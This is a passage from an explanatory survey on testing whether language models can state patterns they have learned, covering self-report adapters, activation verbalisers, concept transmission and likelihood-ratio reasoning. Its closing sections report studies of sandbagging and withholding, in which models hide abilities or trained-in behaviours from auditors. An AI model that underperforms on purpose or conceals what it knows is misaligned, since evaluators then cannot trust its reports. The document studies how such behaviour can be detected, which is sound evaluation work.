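| **Llama-3.1-8B, trained** | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| **Qwen3-8B, trained** | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that about half involved a change. A tester who stopped before training it would have concluded that the model couldn't report the influence of hints. Since Llama also learned to predict many of the results, only Qwen's lead over Llama is evidence of privileged access.

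That access may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. When the task was to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a much larger Llama did worse. Llama-3.1-8B also learned quickly, reaching 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features. This suggests that the information was already easy to access, but it doesn't show that the model could have reported it before training. The trained model also isn't strictly describing itself, because training changes the explainer and the questions are still about the original model.

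Researchers can also train an adapter solely to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this for a wide range of behaviours, and leaves open whether the resulting reports count as introspection. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested that method on seven behaviours they had trained into models, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. It missed some of them entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours. Because some invented behaviours remain, a tester should also try such an adapter on a model without any hidden behaviour, to see what it reports.

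### Having another model read the activations

Sometimes a model's activations contain an answer that its output doesn't. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to assign each query three labels describing the capabilities it calls for. On 29.6% of 920 queries, a probe got all three labels right and the model didn't, while the reverse happened on 3.6%. The comparison favored the probe, which had learned from a training set, while the model saw only four examples.

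An activation verbaliser is a language model that turns another model's activations into sentences. Unlike a probe, it isn't limited to labels chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one kind to answer questions. The tester takes an activation from the model under study, inserts it into the verbaliser at a placeholder in the prompt, and asks a question about it in ordinary language. The verbaliser is trained on questions with known answers, such as which words come before or after the one that produced the activation. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without using the word. The verbaliser named both the goal and the secret word.

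However, a verbaliser can produce a right answer without learning anything about the other model. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the verbaliser might in effect recover the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the problems that make the method hard to evaluate. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge. If an activation reveals that the text mentions Japan, the verbaliser can answer "yen" whether or not the other model knows Japan's currency.

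Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities. They took questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and gave an ordinary copy of the model only the text and the question. With Llama, the copy answered 64% correctly, the same as a trained verbaliser that read the activations. With Ministral, the copy answered 68% correctly and the verbaliser 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the verbaliser on most kinds of question. In another task, the verbaliser had knowledge that the model under study lacked, and the verbaliser often answered from that knowledge.

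These results leave open the possibility that verbalisers may sometimes reveal something private. The word "tree" never appeared in the conversation, though the clues might have given it away. One could check by giving the same conversation to a model without the secret and seeing whether the verbaliser still answers "tree" from that model's activations.

The natural language autoencoder, another kind of verbaliser, has a built-in check on its descriptions, but the check is weak. One model describes an activation in English, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the match close. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good match can't guarantee a true description. If the first model always wrote "cat" for dogs and the second had learned to rebuild dog activations from that word, the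 match would be perfect, but the description would mislead every human reader.

Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell what effect a hint had. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them recovered little of the information. In another study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of hints, and it learned to do so quite accurately. The two studies used different models, but their results suggest that a general description can miss something a model could learn to report when asked about it specifically.

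### Passing a concept from one model to another

A pattern may also have no short description. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* by trying to pass concepts from one language model to another. The sender uses a prompt such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" to label a set of texts. The receiver sees the texts and labels, but not the prompt, and writes the rule it infers. The sender then labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's rule. The better the two sets of labels match, the more of the concept the receiver has put into words.

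Suppose the original prompt gives "yes" for 50 of 100 new jokes, and the receiver's rule is "contains a pun or a twist". That rule gives "yes" for 40 of the 50 surprising jokes and for 10 of the others. Spangher and colleagues measure the match by mutual information, or how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(m; m′) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here m is the original label and m′ is the label from the receiver's rule. The sum covers the four combinations of "yes" and "no", where p(a, b) is the share of jokes in each combination and p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of the two labels. The result is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. An evenly split label has one bit of uncertainty, so this rule removes about 28% of it.

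| Receiver's rule | "Yes" for the 50 surprising jokes | "Yes" for the other 50 | Balanced accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same labels as the original** | 50 | 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| **Contains a pun or a twist** | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| **"Yes" to everything** | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 bits |
| **Exactly reversed** | 0 | 50 | 0% | 1 bit |

A rule that gets every joke backwards would have perfect mutual information but a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two groups of jokes, of zero. The researchers also need to know how much information there was to pass on, because if only 5 of 100 jokes ended with a surprise, even a perfect rule would score 0.29 bits. They use rules that a program can check, such as "contains at least one question mark", as a positive control and shuffled labels as a negative control.

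They ran the test with 14 open models of up to 73 billion parameters, on 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, fiction, journalism and peer review. For each concept, they searched for the sender's best prompt and tracked how transmission changed as the models got more capable.

| Class | Concepts | Transmission in more capable models | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaches** | 321 | Gets as good as for the checkable rules | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
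| **Rising** | 884 | Still improving in the most capable models tested | Structure of a whole text, such as a coherent fictional world |
| **Bounded** | 65 | Levels off below the checkable rules | Identity and social groups, such as a comic voice |

The "rising" class is a forecast, and some of its concepts may level off later. Individual concepts are also hard to classify, since 163 of them had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same class when the data was resampled. The typical content is only a tendency, as 23% of the bounded concepts concerned identity and social groups. A match also doesn't prove that the receiver found the intended concept, because "longer than average" would transmit very well if the sender had actually been picking out long jokes.

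Nothing else the researchers tried helped much with the bounded concepts. Tripling the number of labelled texts from 30 to 90 made no difference, and all 65 concepts stayed below the checkable rules even with GPT-5.6, a far more capable model than the original ones. Conveying concepts through examples barely helped either. Across 449 concepts, adding four labelled examples to the sender's prompt raised mutual information by an average of about 0.006 bits in two models and slightly lowered it in three others.

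Spangher and colleagues suspect that the models lack these concepts, which would make this absent competence. But the senders labelled the bounded concepts as reliably as the others, so they were following some pattern, though it may not have been the concept in the prompt. No receiver managed to state that pattern fully.

### Inexpressible by whom, and to whom

People often agree about the bounded concepts. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those 37. For example, trained annotators largely agreed on whom a dark-humour meme was mocking, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the other two classes, people agreed poorly on about half of the concepts that had been studied, so models and people have different limits.

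This doesn't show that people could state the concepts that the models couldn't transmit. The human studies measured whether people apply a label in the same way, often after shared training, not whether one person can write down another's rule. People may agree about the target of a joke because they share a culture. In the companion study of taste in writing and other creative work, also by Spangher and colleagues, written criteria tended to miss more of people's preferences when more people took part in the judgment, which fits this idea. The researchers don't claim that the missed part is tacit knowledge.

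Whether a pattern is expressible can depend on the listener, even when both speaker and listener are language models. Spangher and colleagues found that the name of a concept was enough for some model families, while others needed a definition. Listeners with about 7 billion parameters most often did best with an explanation of how the concept works. Those with about 70 billion usually did best with the name, definition, explanation and examples together.

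Whether knowledge counts as "inexpressible" depends on the speaker, the listener and the methods tried, so a tester should record all three. For Sherburn's experiment, the tester would record that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on labels, could not state any of ten rules in its own words to a GPT-4 grader. After training on explanations of the other rules, it could sometimes state three of them.

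## Combining the results into a verdict

No matter how often a model fails to describe a pattern, the tester can't tell from those failures alone whether there was one to describe. The tester has to combine them with the results of the other tests. In the table, a false positive is a result that suggests a pattern that isn't there, and a false negative is a result that misses a pattern that is. In the last row, the terms apply to a true self-report instead of a pattern.

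| Test | Inexpressible competence | Absent competence | Withheld competence | Commonest false positive | Commonest false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Answers change only with relevant details | Answers vary, or follow a shortcut | Answers depend on incentives | Stable shortcut | Wording that blocks recall |
| **Recognition and hints** | Often succeeds | Chance | Chance or below | Elimination of bad options | Hint unsuited to the task |
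| **Probing** | Readable and used | No better than text alone | Readable | Information present but unused | Wrong layer or token |
| **Calibration** | Tracks correctness, or flat | Flat, or tracks difficulty | Stated confidence misleads | Spotting hard questions | Coarse stated numbers |
| **Transfer** | Helps on new tasks | No more help than on a control task | Helps once incentives change | New task has its own shortcut | Pattern tied to old format |
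| **Articulation** | Wrong in every format tried | Wrong or generic | Right once incentives change | Rule guessed from general knowledge | Insensitive question |

Real results rarely fit one column. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered its score for listing the constraints from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A probe beat the base rate by only 6.4 percentage points, and the model's own answers were more accurate than the probe. The researchers conclude that the model had trouble listing its constraints on request but had not lost access to them in general.

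### A model that sorts machine logs

In an invented example, a factory fine-tunes a language model on machine logs that engineers have labelled "faulty" or "sound", and the model then sorts 92 of 100 new logs correctly. An engineer suspects it has learned that a machine is faulty if its temperature keeps rising after the cooling fan starts. The model's explanation for its verdicts is that faulty logs contain more error messages. But the model's verdicts stay the same when a tester deletes the error messages, so that explanation is wrong.

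To find out how much each test result is worth, the tester needs controls. They fine-tune 100 copies of the original model on logs where only the temperature pattern predicts the label, and 100 on logs where only other cues do. After giving all 200 the same tests, the tester calculates a likelihood ratio for each result:

likelihood ratio = share of models with the pattern that give the result / share of models without it that give the result

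| Result for the factory's model | Same result, of 100 with the pattern | Same result, of 100 without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency: verdicts survive harmless edits** | 90 | 18 | 5 |
| **Recognition: picks a wrong rule from four** | 60 | 75 | 0.8 |
| **Probing: a probe finds the temperature pattern** | 90 | 18 | 5 |
| **Calibration: more confident when right** | 75 | 60 | 1.25 |
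| **Transfer: sorts logs from a second factory** | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| **Articulation: states a wrong rule in every format** | 90 | 90 | 1 |

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the pattern is present, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is absent. The wrong rule has a ratio of 1 because the controls gave wrong rules equally often with and without the pattern. So the model's bad explanation, which prompted the question, is not evidence either way.

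Before the tests, the tester puts the odds of the pattern at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), since models often find easier cues. Each result multiplies the odds by its ratio. The six ratios multiply to 250, which would raise the odds to 62.5 to 1 (a probability of 98%).

These ratios are only as reliable as the controls. With ten models that have the pattern and ten that don't, 9 passes against 1 would give a ratio of 9, but one more pass among the models without the pattern would cut it to 4.5. Those models also have to include some with plausible shortcuts, or a test that a shortcut can pass will look much stronger than it is.

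### When one shortcut passes two tests

The 98% figure is too high. The University of Dundee's *Parallel evidence schemes*, part of a forensic science textbook, explains that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Here, passing one test must not make passing another more likely, either among models with the pattern or among models without it.

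Suppose most of the factory's faulty machines run old firmware, which prints its version at the top of each log. A model could sort the logs by that line alone. The harmless edits in the consistency test leave the line in place. The probe can also succeed by detecting this line, because the line and the temperature pattern usually occur together in this factory.

*ANCHOR* (2026) gives a formula for two signals with a shared hidden cause. Let s be the share of models without the pattern that have the shortcut. If a model with the shortcut passes either test with probability θ, and a model without it passes with probability 1 − θ, then

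share passing both = sθ² + (1 − s)(1 − θ)²

With s = 0.16 and θ = 0.97, 18% of the models without the pattern pass the first test, 18% pass the second, and 15% pass both. If the tests were independent, about 3% would pass both.

| | With the pattern | Without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes one test** | 90% | 18% | 5 |
| **Passes both, if the tests are independent** | 81% | 3.24% | 25 |
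| **Passes both, with a shared shortcut** | 81% | 15% | 5.4 |

Once the model has passed one of these tests, passing the other adds almost nothing. Without the transfer result, the tester who multiplied would have put the odds at 6.25 to 1 (86%), when the correct odds were 1.35 to 1 (57%). The transfer result raises the correct odds to 13.5 to 1 (93%), so it provides most of the evidence for the pattern.

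The same thing happens in medicine. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* reports that 69 patients tested positive on all five tests for a bacterial infection, while a model that assumed the tests were independent predicted 49. Velsko (2013), in *Conditional Dependence in Microbial Forensic Assays*, gives a more extreme example with made-up but plausible numbers. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a genetic test and an antibody test for a pathogen gives about 300 million, but the true ratio for two positive results is 67,000, compared with 49,000 for the genetic test alone.

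Tests of language models can share a less obvious weakness. Xia and colleagues found that the average failure rate of other models on a word was a better predictor than any probe of the model's own activations. A probe and a confidence score may therefore both be detecting which questions are hard, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

Ignoring every test that overlaps with another would be a mistake too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for k sources whose errors follow a normal distribution and have correlation ρ:

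equivalent number of independent sources = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. Shao and colleagues also told models to count only one report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. It is better to run both tests on the same controls and count how many models pass both.

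### The same tests on a model with only a shortcut

Now suppose the factory's model has learned only the firmware line. It still survives the harmless edits, passes the probe, is more confident when it is right, picks a wrong rule and mentions error messages. So far its results match those of the model in the first run, so the odds are again 1.35 to 1.

In the second factory, every machine runs the same firmware, so the line no longer helps and the model fails to sort the logs. Of the controls, 20% of those with the pattern and 92% of those without it fail this test, so a failure has a ratio of 0.22. The odds of the pattern fall to 0.29 to 1, a probability of 23%. A tester who had multiplied the two ratios of 5 would still put the probability at 58%, more likely than not.

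The transfer test exposed the shortcut without the tester having to guess what it was, but it didn't identify the shortcut, and one in five models with the real pattern would also have failed. The next step is to look for what differs between the two factories' logs and edit it. If deleting the firmware line from faulty logs makes the model classify them as sound, the tester has found the shortcut.

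Sorting real logs has this problem. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, tested six small detectors on logs from a file storage system. When they split the logs at random, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same event counts as some training session. One detector had an average precision of 1.000, meaning it ranked essentially every abnormal session above the normal ones. When they kept sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, that detector's score fell to 0.624, and the detector that had come fifth on the random split came first, with 0.867. The new test sets also had different mixes of sessions, so not all of the drop is due to lost repetition, but the random split couldn't show which detector would do best on unfamiliar logs.

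### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Results that allow it |
|---|---|
| **Pattern supported and not yet articulated** | High odds, including a test that likely shortcuts fail, and no correct description |
| **Pattern supported and articulated after better questioning** | The same odds, and a correct description that general knowledge doesn't explain |
| **No pattern found at a stated sensitivity** | Failure on tests that models with the pattern usually pass |
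| **Undetermined** | Odds near even, unexplained conflicts or no suitable controls |

The model in the first run gets the first verdict. The tester should record the odds, the starting odds and each way of asking that failed. The words "not yet" matter because a later attempt may work, as it did for the Qwen3 checkpoint that described its preferences better when it could reason in writing.

If the log model states the temperature rule after such reasoning, its verdict changes to the second, unless the original model gives the same rule when given the same question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an activation verbaliser's description can't establish that the state is as described, so such a description would only be a new hypothesis to test.

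The model with the shortcut gets the third verdict. The transfer test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects the pattern in 80 of 100 models that have it. A second transfer task with the same sensitivity would reduce the share of misses from 20% to 4% if the two tasks miss models independently. Without the transfer test, both models would be undetermined at 57%.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. When Blandfort and Pawar compared the self-reports of frontier and small models, they decided in advance that an advantage below 0.05 would count as negligible. Their results couldn't rule out a larger advantage, so they didn't claim that the two groups were equal.

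*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets a similar standard for claims about a model's internals. A negative result supports only "not established", and only for the pathway tested. A positive result has to beat a control that lacks the specific information being tested for. In one experiment, a hint in the prompt pushed models towards a wrong answer, and Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that carried the hint into the model's later explanation. In one model, changing the activations along the best candidate direction had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random one. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the hint named.

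### When only the outputs are available

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes activations and fine-tuning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

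A tester who has only a model's outputs can still check consistency, offer options and hints, measure how much sampled answers vary, ask how confident the model is, set new tasks and try different ways of asking for the rule. They can also compare the answers with those of other models. They cannot use probes, ablations or any transfer test that requires training.

Leaving out the probe barely changes the odds for the log model. They come to 12.5 to 1 instead of 13.5 to 1, because the probe shared its weakness with the consistency test. Losing the controls would matter more, because a tester who can't fine-tune the factory's model has to build controls from an open model and assume that the ratios carry over.

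Withholding is much harder to deal with, but forensic psychiatry offers one test. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability and had to choose the more valuable of two sets of coins. He chose wrongly more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten wrong in a row about 0.1% of the time, so he almost certainly knew the answers and was avoiding them.

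A score below chance is strong evidence of withholding, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that many people who fake a deficit deliberately answer at random. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options. With 500 questions for each combination of model and subject, the test could reliably detect an accuracy of 6% or less, but none of the twelve combinations fell below the 10% expected by chance. Two models mostly ignored the instruction, and the third favoured options in the middle of the list. When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the least likely answer, two of them scored as low as 2.4% and 3%, which shows that they could avoid right answers even though telling them to underperform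 hadn't made them do so.

Persuading a model to be frank is no more dependable. Blandfort and Pawar found that a slang version of their question, which presented the misbehaviour as normal, got informative answers from one model that had denied everything. The slang version didn't work on the other models they tried.

More access doesn't solve the problem either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train some of five models to hide abilities and another team try to find out which. With outputs and probes, the second team misjudged four of the five models, and it still misjudged three when it could also train them. Training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in scores didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

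The log model sorts well, so it isn't hiding its ability to sort. It could still be withholding its rule, perhaps because a developer's instructions or earlier training discourage it from discussing how it decides. A tester may be able to remove the instructions, but can't undo the training through a chat window. "Not yet articulated" therefore includes cases where the model could state its rule but doesn't, as well as cases where it can't.
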